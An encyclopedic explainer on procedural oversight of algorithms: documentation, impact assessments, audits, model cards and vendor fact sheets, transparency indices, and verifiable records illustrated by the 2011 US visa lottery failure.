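# Procedural oversight of algorithms: documentation, impact assessment and external review

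## What procedural oversight is and why it is proposed in place of detailed rules

Procedural oversight of algorithms is a form of regulation that requires an organisation to document its systems, assess how they may affect people and submit to review, but leaves most design choices to the organisation. Detailed rules instead specify what a system may do or what result it must reach, for instance through a ban on facial recognition or a ceiling on error rates. Legislators have considered both for software that ranks job applicants, scores benefit claims, recommends videos or, more recently, answers questions on almost any subject.

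Procedural oversight relies mainly on three procedures. Documentation is the written or machine-generated record of how people built a system, what it is for, how they tested it and what it did. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study, usually done before deployment, of whom a system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. External review is carried out by someone outside the organisation, usually as an audit. The auditor checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

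The names vary from law to law, but Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) found a common core in the four American and European bills and laws they compared in *Obligations to assess*. All four would require developers to examine how their systems affect people, in addition to the error rates and efficiency that engineers already measure. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, uses the term conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, by self-declaration or through an outside body. Oduro and colleagues found that developers would have to track much the same features of a system for a conformity assessment as for an American impact assessment.

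### One system, three procedures

In a hypothetical example, a national agency pays a housing allowance to 200,000 households and suspects that some claims are false. It buys a statistical model from a software company. The model, fitted to the results of past investigations, gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Each year the agency sends the 2,000 highest-scoring claims to its investigators, and it plans to withhold payment on those claims until the investigators finish.

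The company first documents the system. Its developers record that they fitted the model to 30,000 past investigations, and that "fraud" in those files means an investigator's verdict, not a court's. They also record that they tried postcode as an input and dropped it, and that one in four claims flagged in tests was fraudulent. Once the system is running, the company also logs each score with the time and the model version. The agency's buyers read the developers' record before they sign, engineers consult it when they change the model, and lawyers check the log if a claimant sues. These readers can't learn from the documentation whether one in four is good enough.

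Officials consider that in the impact assessment, before launch. If the test result holds, 1,500 honest households a year will go without the allowance for some weeks, and some of them will fall behind with the rent. They also notice that people with irregular wages score high because their declared income varies. So they commit the agency to keep paying until a caseworker has read the file and decided otherwise, and to tell the claimant why. The most important reader of the assessment is the senior official who can still cancel the project. A regulator or the public may also read it if the law entitles them to a copy.

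An assessment can miss harm if officials choose the wrong things to measure. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment in fields from the environment to human rights, distinguishes impacts, which are the quantities assessors have agreed to measure, such as a gap in error rates between men and women, from harms, which are what happens to people, such as losing a job. In the invented agency, the wrongly flagged claims are the impact and the rent arrears are the harm. The report also points out that a system can hurt people while working exactly as specified. Even a fraud score that made no errors might frighten eligible families out of claiming, and error rates would not show this.

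A year after launch, an auditor checks the agency's promise in the assessment that no payment would stop before a caseworker had read the file. She draws 400 flagged claims and compares the time each payment stopped with the time someone opened the file. In 60 of them, the payment stopped first. Her report goes to the agency's board and to the ministry above it. She needed the assessment to establish what the agency had promised, and the log of times to check whether it kept that promise without relying on its word.

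### Who reviews, and what they review

How much confidence a reviewer's conclusion justifies, which auditors call its assurance, depends partly on who the reviewer is. In a first-party review, an organisation examines itself, as when an agency's own employee reviews the software it uses. A second-party reviewer is a contractor or customer with an interest in the result, such as a consultancy hired by the company that supplies the software, or the agency itself when it checks that company. A third-party reviewer is an independent outsider. Legislators often blur these differences. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" in a law may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous outside examination with access to the data.

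An auditor can examine a system or the organisation that runs it. For a fraud score used by an agency, auditing the system means examining the score itself and its inputs, errors and logs. Auditing the organisation means checking whether anyone at the agency is responsible for the score, whether staff follow the written procedure, and whether complaints reach the people who could change the model. One audit can miss what the other would find, since a system that passes its test can go wrong later if nobody is watching it, and a well-run organisation can still have a bad model.

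The civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 was an organisational audit. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace examined the company's policies on hate speech, voter suppression and election misinformation, and published 89 pages of findings in July 2020. The German Marshall Fund treats the case as an example of the limits of first- and second-party audits, though it credits them with real independence of judgement. The auditors chose their own criteria, so nobody could compare their conclusions with those of an audit of another company.

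### Where the procedures came from

Procedural oversight was used in other fields before it was applied to algorithms. American securities law has required listed companies to submit their accounts to independent accountants since the 1930s, and advocates of algorithm audits often have that profession in mind. Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2021 law-review article, traces it to the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in the United States in 1970. Before the Act, federal agencies had no routine for considering environmental damage. The Act requires them to write an environmental impact statement, which sets out a project's likely effects and the reasons for the choices made. Congress also put ambitious environmental goals into the text, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Act's demands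 were essentially procedural, so an agency may go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage.

Privacy law later adopted the impact assessment. American federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments for new information systems since 2002, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires companies and public bodies to assess high-risk uses of personal data.

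In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of important algorithms, which would involve reviewing plans beforehand, monitoring algorithms in use and investigating failures. In January 2017 the American policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, issued seven principles. One was that organisations should record models, data and decisions so that an auditor can examine them if someone suspects harm.

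*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a fuller scheme for public agencies only. Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish its definition of an automated decision system, disclose the new system's purpose and reach, assess the dangers to affected communities, and propose how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running. The public would then comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it. The agency would have to renew the assessment from time to time.

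Reisman and colleagues wanted their scheme to apply however an agency acquired its software. They had in mind New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir had given the police its platform free of charge, so the city council was unaware of it. After the press reported the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. They also contrasted their scheme, which combines self-assessment with external review, with the European data protection assessment, which organisations need not publish and which gives outside researchers no role.

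### The argument for procedure

Procedural oversight of algorithms is management-based regulation applied to software, and the idea is older than the debate about algorithms. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to analyse its own hazards and write a plan to control them, but leaves the content of the plan largely to the firm. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps while the firm is acting, and performance-based regulation sets a result that the firm's output must reach. In the debate about algorithms, these last two types are called detailed rules.

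Meat processing is an example of procedural oversight. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which seldom reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each processor to chart its production, identify every point where it could control a hazard, set a limit for that point, monitor it, and record what it did when a reading fell outside the limit. The processor chooses the limits and the methods. Government inspectors can review the plan and the records, and they can take their own samples rather than rely on the paperwork alone.

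Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work well because firms know more than the government about their risks and about cheap ways to reduce them, managers are more likely to obey rules they wrote themselves, and different firms will try different solutions. But they do not recommend it everywhere. Their reasoning starts from what regulation costs the government, and the choice depends on how hard it is to measure the results society cares about and how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time.

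| | Firms similar and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results cheap to measure | Technology- or performance-based rules can work | Performance-based rules can work |
| Results costly to measure | Technology-based rules can work | Management-based regulation has its strongest case |

Even in the last cell, the benefit is described as only potential. The firm has to take the public goal seriously in its planning and then carry out the plan, and a regulator may fail to make it do either. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but it does not require them to follow the plans, which stay secret.

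Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place artificial intelligence in that last cell. A film recommender, a cancer detector and a chatbot share little beyond a family of techniques, and each changes whenever its maker retrains it. Regulators would have to know in advance which designs or results to prescribe, but they know far less than developers do. Well-meant rules can also fail. If a law bans race as an input, a model may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and a blunt enough ban could keep developers from using the data that would reveal the discrimination. Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", a duty of continuous management that lets the technology develop in different directions under human oversight.

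Selbst adds that detailed rules would be partly guesswork, because the public knows that algorithms can discriminate or injure people but not which development decisions lead to which harms. Developers have little incentive to find out and tell the public.

The case for procedure is strongest for general-purpose systems and for laws that cover many kinds of software, and much weaker for a law about a single use whose errors can be counted. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept performance tests for narrow tasks, such as requiring an AI-assisted brake to stop the car as well as any other brake. The hypothetical fraud score is also narrow. The agency learns after each investigation whether the flag was right, so a legislature could set a limit on wrongful flags. It could not easily write one limit that also made sense for a hiring tool and a chatbot.

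This approach has its longest record in environmental protection. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that such strategies can yield positive results, but not results large or dependable enough to make them the main means of protecting the environment.

### The objection: firms can comply and change nothing

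Flexibility is an advantage of procedural rules, but it also lets firms follow them without serving their purpose. Selbst argues at length that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Only the firm has the knowledge to assess its system, so the law must leave the assessment to the firm and stay somewhat vague about how to do it. Compliance staff, who work for a company that exists to make money, then interpret this vague duty in terms their colleagues recognise, such as the risk of a lawsuit or damage to the brand, and their interpretation favours profit where it conflicts with fairness.

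The same pattern appeared earlier outside computing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, on whose work Selbst draws, studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. They set up personnel offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses, but many of these measures were hollow. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, whether or not the workplace had become more equal. This is called symbolic compliance, where paperwork and offices show adherence to a rule without changing the conduct it was meant to change. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found similar habits in privacy law, and watched privacy professionals share their protocols at conferences. Algorithmic impact assessments also allow symbolic compliance, because they are open-ended by design and the firm completes them itself.

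Audits are open to the same charge. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance and so credit a company with work it has not done. One of its examples is the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessors measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted an outside assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period it had lost several court rulings over its services, some of which suggested violations of federal wiretapping law.

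Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, reach the same result by mathematics. In their model a vendor chooses how open to inspection its AI system will be and how much effort to spend on reducing harm. A customer buys only if the openness reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the system, knowing that a change of vendor would be expensive. The regulator can punish only on evidence. The vendor's best choice is to stop exactly at the minimum openness and to set its effort on harm, *e*, at

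*e* = (*P* / *k*) × (*H* + *A*)

up to the point where no harm remains. Here *P* is the size of the penalty, *k* the cost of effort, *H* the vendor's exposure to evidence that it and its customer generate, and *A* the extra exposure that an independent audit creates. The vendor controls much of *H*. It has no control over *A*.

In the worked example, an untreated system does harm with probability 0.6. When switching is expensive and nobody audits, the vendor meets every visible requirement, yet the probability falls only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding an independent audit to easier switching lowers it to zero. The zero depends heavily on the chosen numbers, because the audit is assumed to add as much exposure as certain detection would. None of these figures are real-world measurements, but the model shows that full paperwork and avoidable harm can coexist even when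 every party behaves rationally and nobody lies.

### Selbst's reply, and the industry's preference

Selbst nevertheless defends impact assessments, which he says have two aims. The first is to make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design. He expects this to fail in firms that merely comply. The second is to record what developers decided and why, so that courts, regulators and the public can learn from it. This aim can be achieved despite a good deal of poor compliance, because firms in the same business run into similar problems. Once enough of them have written usable records, a few evasive ones do limited damage.

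He cites a study that shows what such a record might hold. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with the data scientists of a company that supplied car dealers with the names of possible borrowers. The team turned the company's goal of keeping its dealers as customers into finding them better leads, then into matching leads to dealers, then into predicting credit scores. The team's data contained only overlapping bands of scores, so it settled on predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Nobody could reconstruct those steps from the finished product. A court deciding whether an employer or lender had passed over a fairer alternative would need this kind of history, but firms currently have little reason to write it down.

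The reply is good, but it requires time, as Selbst concedes. A legislature that has passed a weak law may not return to the subject, and some uses, such as facial recognition, call for faster and stricter action. The reply also depends on companies being candid. A company that fears lawsuits will write blandly, and a regulator will learn very little from bland assessments, however many it receives. Selbst proposes that the law itself specify which harms count and set some minimum results, with discretion only above that minimum. This puts a few detailed rules back into the procedure, but firms may then treat the minimum as their whole duty and the regulator as an opponent.

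Technology companies have generally preferred internal assessment to mandatory outside audits, and some of their reasons are not self-serving. Their own developers understand the system best and can act before launch, while outside inspection may expose trade secrets. Audits also need agreed criteria, and the German Marshall Fund, which favours audits, admits that there is no settled idea of what an algorithmic audit is. Selbst grants that firms cooperate more willingly when the process is flexible and private, and supposes that this is why European data protection assessments are not made public.

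However, Data & Society observes that companies have strong economic reasons to keep accountability internal, whether or not it works better that way. Edelman's findings also matter most where outsiders cannot inspect what a company does. The industry's argument is convincing as a case for starting with internal assessment, but much less so as a case for relying on it alone. Outside assessors would not be a complete solution either because, as Selbst warns, they are likely to depend on the industry they assess for their income.

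### Four questions to ask of any procedure

Much therefore depends on details that a statute may settle in a line or leave out altogether.

The result of an assessment can depend on who sets the criteria. Google's assessors could report success because they applied Google's own goals. A government can write the criteria into its rules, as New York City did for bias audits of hiring software, or leave the criteria to a standards body, an organisation whose members agree on technical or management specifications.

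When the organisation under audit (the auditee) chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to report favourably. A field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this incentive distorts audit reports.

A reviewer with black-box access can only query the system and look at its outputs, while one with white-box access can inspect its internal workings. A reviewer who is auditing the organisation also needs access to its records and staff.

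A company may not have to act on a bad finding. When Facebook's auditors delivered a damning one, the company's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that it would put more of their proposals into practice but would not make "every change they call for", and nothing obliged it to.

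## Model cards and vendor fact sheets: what developers write down

An assessor or auditor usually begins with the documents that a system's developers have written. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed standard forms for these documents so that developers don't have to decide each time what to include. The best known are the datasheet (for a dataset), the model card (for a trained model), the system card (for a finished product) and the fact sheet, which a public buyer asks a vendor to complete. People write all four, unlike logs, which software generates as it runs. The forms are voluntary unless a buyer or a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems.

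### What goes on each form

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of operating limits and test results with each component. In a datasheet, the people who built a dataset explain why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains and what is missing. They also describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and whether the people in it consented. Finally, they list suitable and unsuitable uses, the terms of distribution, and who will correct errors.

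In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages about a single trained model. Its most distinctive requirement is that developers report error rates for each group of people the model may affect, and for combinations of groups, such as older women, as well as the overall rate.

A system card describes the whole product people use, including the filters, instructions and monitoring that the company adds to the model. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request only because of a filter that the model alone lacks. System cards have no agreed template. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025 and found that each company emphasised different things. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make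 the model misbehave. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail on what the model might do when acting on its own, and included tests based on the company's published safety framework.

American cities and counties mostly buy AI from vendors, many of them small. In 2023 some of these local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition publishes a fact sheet of 23 open-ended questions, in which vendors describe their product's purpose, training data, performance, any independent evaluations, the conditions in which it works badly, and their own policies on responsible AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that hundreds of vendors have used the form. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry, and a vendor that wants to join has to submit one.

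### A worked model card

The company that sells the fraud score in the housing allowance example might complete the nine sections of a model card as follows.

| Section | What belongs in it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Claim Score 2.1, March 2026; decision trees; commercial licence; email address |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Choosing claims for an investigator to read; not for stopping payments |
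| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Steady or irregular wages |
| Metrics | Measures of error and the cut-off | Wrongful flags and missed fraud, at a score of 80 or more |
| Evaluation data | What the developers tested on | 10,000 past investigations, kept out of training |
| Training data | What the model learned from | 30,000 past investigations; "fraud" means the investigator's verdict |
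| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group | Next table |
| Ethical considerations | Risks to people and steps taken | A wrongful flag can delay an allowance; postcode left out |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps | Untested on claims that nobody investigated |

| Test result | Steady wages | Irregular wages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 640 | 160 | 800 |
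| Fraudulent claims flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| Share of honest claims wrongly flagged | 4.3% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Share of fraudulent claims missed | 81% | 50% | 75% |

A buyer can work out from the second table that the model classified 88% of the claims correctly, since it flagged 200 fraudulent ones and left 8,600 honest ones alone. A model that flagged no claims would have done better, classifying 92% correctly. If the vendor had reported only accuracy, 88% would have sounded respectable and the buyer could not have made this comparison.

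The buyer can also see that the model flags honest people with irregular wages three and a half times as often as honest people with steady wages, a gap that is not visible in the overall wrongful-flag rate of 6.5%. However, the model misses less fraud among people with irregular wages. A higher cut-off for them would flag fewer honest claimants but would also let more fraud through. The agency has to decide whether to make that trade-off, using the figures on the card.

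The card's figures have other limits. Investigators picked the test claims because something looked suspicious, so the rates may differ among claimants in general. They may also differ at the cut-off the agency ends up using, since it plans to flag a fixed number of claims each year. If past investigators were harsher on irregular earners, some claims labelled as fraud in the test data were honest, and the true rate of wrongful flags in that group is probably above 15.2%. The company tested no other groups, so the card has no results for ethnicity or disability. The buyer also has no independent confirmation of any figure in the card.

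### What 39 vendors told local governments

Few real vendors supply this much. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive) and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials, for about 20 hours in all.

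Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score on this. On training data, 22 sheets earned the lowest score, ten earned the middle one, and the other seven had a substantive answer. One vendor disclosed only that its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images". In the sheets with the middle score, vendors named a type of data, such as old project files from municipal permit offices, but rarely the municipalities that had supplied it.

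The answers on performance were no better. Twenty-one sheets contained no results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. Vendors who did give numbers often described the test data only as internal or proprietary, and none had used a public dataset on which a buyer could repeat the test. One claimed 90% accuracy based on internal testing, but as the worked card shows, a model that does nothing may score higher than that. Many vendors also left the question about responsible AI blank, supplied a broken link or replied that their policies were still in progress.

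The study measured how informative the answers were but did not test the products, so a sheet with a high score could still be false. The sample is also small and comes from a single coalition, and every vendor interviewed had 200 employees or fewer. Larger companies, or developers writing for other developers, might do better.

### How completely developers fill in model cards

Developers writing for other developers do not do much better. The evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model and its card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card in October 2022. Of those cards, 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations. Dataset cards, the site's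 counterpart to datasheets, were less common. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of 6,758 datasets had a card with any content in July 2022.

Cards have since become more common, but most are short. By August 2025 about two-thirds of some two million models had one, with a median length of roughly 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In the largest recent check of their contents, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an automatic extraction tool over the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a named dataset for 39% of them, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions held more than placeholder text.

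These figures probably understate what developers write, because the tool may not recognise information in ordinary prose. It found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12. The figure for limitations is 17% in both 2022 and 2026, but the two counts used different methods and samples, so reporting may still have improved. In both counts, developers described how they built a model far more often than how it fails.

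Even with complete cards, a buyer can find it hard to compare models. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for information about usage. A thorough card is also weak evidence of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which drew on manual inspection of cards, found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and its model's performance.

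### The largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what the biggest companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its score, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

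*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives 13 companies a mean score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although a model may score well on a test only because the questions were in its training data. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, some of which belongs in the first section of a model card.

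The mean had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall to 41 can't be treated as a measured loss of 17 points, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and deliberately made several others stricter. What individual companies stopped doing is better evidence of retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but withheld both figures a year later. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index fell from 74% to 30%, and one that declined told the researchers its team was too busy.

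A company's rank also depends heavily on who sets the criteria. Mamirov and colleagues place xAI among the best-documented developers, with a score of about 80%. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a commentary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that xAI shares nothing about its data, its risks or how it reduces them. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their marks for safety tests and severe risks and have language models do the grading, while Stanford's researchers devote 34 of their 100 indicators to data, computing power and other inputs. Stanford also scored Grok 3, whereas the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed by hand included those for the later Grok 4.1, so xAI may have begun to write more.

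### Why the documents go wrong

The questions on the forms are open-ended and seldom prescribe a measure. One vendor answered the GovAI fact sheet's question about performance by saying that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. That is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. Liang and colleagues similarly found that developers on Hugging Face tended to publish one average over the whole test set, which can hide systematic errors in a subgroup. A form that required the rates of wrongful flags and missed cases, the cut-off, and the size and source of the test set would leave much less room for such omissions.

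Vendors also use fact sheets as marketing. They told Kuehnert and colleagues that the sheets helped them stand out from competitors because the GovAI registry is public and searchable, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. But vendors assume that rivals can use public records requests to obtain whatever they send a government, and they regard their methods as their advantage. The openness that lets journalists read the sheets therefore leads vendors to include less detail. Governments could split the form into a public part on purpose, results and known failures, and a confidential part on methods for the buyer's own reviewers, though vendors would still have to be willing to publish bad results.

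Some vendors cannot answer even if they want to. A small company that builds a permit-checking tool on a model from OpenAI has no access to that model's training data, and the Index suggests that OpenAI will not publish much about it. Software that drafts the documents does not remove this problem. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model wrote cards from developers' published files and left considerably more sections empty when the researchers withheld the scientific paper about the model being documented.

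Usually nobody verifies the answers. The GovAI Coalition reviews fact sheets mainly for completeness, not for accuracy or technical quality, and leaves each government to interpret them. Uninformative text, such as the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face, can pass a completeness check. Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone.

Documents also go out of date. The worked card covers version 2.1, and its error rates may no longer hold once the company retrains the model. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise documents after major changes to a model, though they did not measure how often revisions happen. Automation may be part of the remedy. Liang and colleagues found that model-building software had written about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact automatically while building the model. Developers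 could have the same software recalculate the group error rates whenever they retrain.

### What a partial document is good for

Kuehnert and colleagues want governments to keep using the fact sheet, and argue that its main value is in starting a conversation between buyer and vendor. If a vendor claims to control bias through mandatory human review, for example, the buyer can ask who reviews, how many cases they review, and how often they overrule the model. One official described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted that the city was not trying to catch it out. The city and the vendor then worked together to improve the system.

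A specific claim also helps outsiders. A buyer can ask for the data behind "90% accuracy", or run the product on 500 of its own cases before paying. A journalist can compare a tool's stated purpose with how the police use it, and an auditor can hold a company to its published error rate. Even a field left blank is informative if the buyer can refuse the product.

This defence works best for large buyers that have technical staff and have not yet signed a contract. In the interviews, both officials and vendors admitted that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers, and a small town is unlikely to run its own trial. The defence also works only for claims specific enough to be proved false. An auditor could not test "high accuracy", which one vendor offered. Selbst hopes that regulators will learn how firms make decisions from many imperfect records taken together. Vagueness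 is a problem there too, because regulators would not learn much from seven informative answers on training data out of 39.

### Whether writing changes what developers do

The early advocates of datasheets and model cards hoped to inform readers, but they also expected that a developer who had to write down the error rate for each group would notice a bad one and fix it. No published study appears to show that this happens.

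*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which eight participants used DocML, a tool that prompts them for the sections of a model card while they work on their code. All eight corrected at least one inconsistency in a card they had received, and participants thought more broadly about what documentation should cover. But the researchers observed changes only to documents, not to models, and could not follow anyone over a longer period.

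Liang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on readers. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards appeared with downloads of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately. This suggests that users value documentation, which gives developers a commercial reason to write it. However, the models' own developers did not write the cards, and nobody changed the models.

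The Index has changed what companies disclose, at least for a time. In 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for answering the researchers. Many of these companies scored lower or stopped taking part the following year, and Wan and colleagues did not examine whether any of them had changed how they built their models. A large company could test whether documentation has that effect by requiring a randomly chosen half of its teams to complete the table of group error rates before release, and comparing the models that the two halves ship.

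## The 2011 visa lottery failure and records that can be checked

Model cards and fact sheets contain what developers choose to write, and readers usually have to trust that it is accurate. Computer scientists have also designed records that an outsider can check by calculation. The US State Department's 2011 visa lottery has become the standard example of why such records are useful.

Each year the United States offers 50,000 permanent residence visas to people from countries that have sent few immigrants. Congress requires the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order". The Department draws 100,000 names, and the winners may apply for a visa. For the 2012 visas it received almost 15 million entries during thirty days in the autumn of 2010.

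The Department posted the results online on 1 May 2011. Within days people were complaining that nearly all the winners had entered on 5 or 6 October, the first two days of the entry period. About 22,000 winners had seen their results by the time the Department shut the page on 5 May, according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the judgment of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the lawsuit that followed. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the draw because a computer error had kept it from being fair and random. The Department at first said that over 90% of the winners had entered on the first two days, and the former head of the office responsible for the software later swore that the figure was 98%.

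The regulations prescribe three steps. The Department numbers the entries in each region roughly as they arrive, a computer shuffles the numbers, and the Department takes as many as it needs from the top of the shuffled list. In 2011 a new program failed to shuffle the numbers and selected entries in the order they were stored on the hard drives. The 2% of winners who had entered later were also selected because of where their entries were stored, since the database had left gaps at busy moments and afterwards filled them with newer entries.

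The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributed the failure to inadequate testing. In November 2010 managers had dropped a commercial statistics package that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor tested whether each region had the right limit and whether the total was correct, but not whether the order was random. The department's independent verification team took no part. Comparing the winners' entry dates with everyone else's before the results went online would have revealed the error.

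Ilya Smirnov, one of the 22,000, sued to make the Department honour the first draw. He lost, and most of the plaintiffs were not selected in the second draw. On appeal, Smirnov argued that the official account of what the program had done could not explain some of the winners from 6 October, because he estimated that their regions' quotas should have filled the day before. He had no way to rerun the draw to check this, and the judges called his argument "little more than guesswork" and accepted the former official's sworn explanation.

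### Procedural regularity

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the lottery to explain what it calls procedural regularity. An organisation achieves this by showing that it fixed a rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. It must have recorded the rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect, a reviewer must be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party can have controlled any random numbers.

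Publishing the source code would not have been enough to let outsiders check the draw, because the lottery software seems to have taken its random numbers from the computer's operating system, and a second run would have produced different winners. Publishing the entries would have revealed who had entered, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the US government rewards its informants with visas. The Department could have replaced names with record numbers, but then an official could have assigned a winning number to a friend after the draw.

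### The log, the commitment and the proof

The remedies rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint.

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. In a simple design, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it. If an official edits entry 500, every later fingerprint changes, and the last one no longer matches the copy the agency published when entries closed. A Merkle tree serves the same purpose but makes single entries easier to check. The software fingerprints the entries, then pairs of fingerprints, then pairs of those, until a single "root" is left. With the published root and 24 fingerprints, one for each level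 of the tree, an entrant could confirm that her entry was among the 15 million. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies this to language models running on strangers' computers. The operator publishes roots for the model's intermediate calculations, and checkers rerun unpredictably chosen parts of the work and compare the results.

A cryptographic commitment lets an agency fix data, such as a program or a secret number, without revealing it until later. The agency joins the data to a random string called the opening key and publishes the fingerprint of the two together, from which readers can't deduce the data. When the agency later reveals the data and the key, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. An agency could refuse to reveal them, but Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish it and assume the worst about the data.

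The agency must also decide where its random numbers come from. A program can derive all of them from one short starting number, the seed, and anyone who has the seed can rerun the draw. But whoever chooses the seed can also control who wins. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining a number that the agency committed to beforehand with others that it cannot influence, such as those on balls drawn at a public ceremony.

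Finally, the agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed entries, produces the announced winners. The proof does not reveal the entries. To make the proof, the agency's software writes the whole calculation as a list of equations and commits to the numbers in them. The checker tests combinations of the equations, chosen at random so that the agency could not predict them. If even one equation is false, the test almost certainly fails. Extra random numbers mask the values the checker sees.

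### A lottery with five entrants

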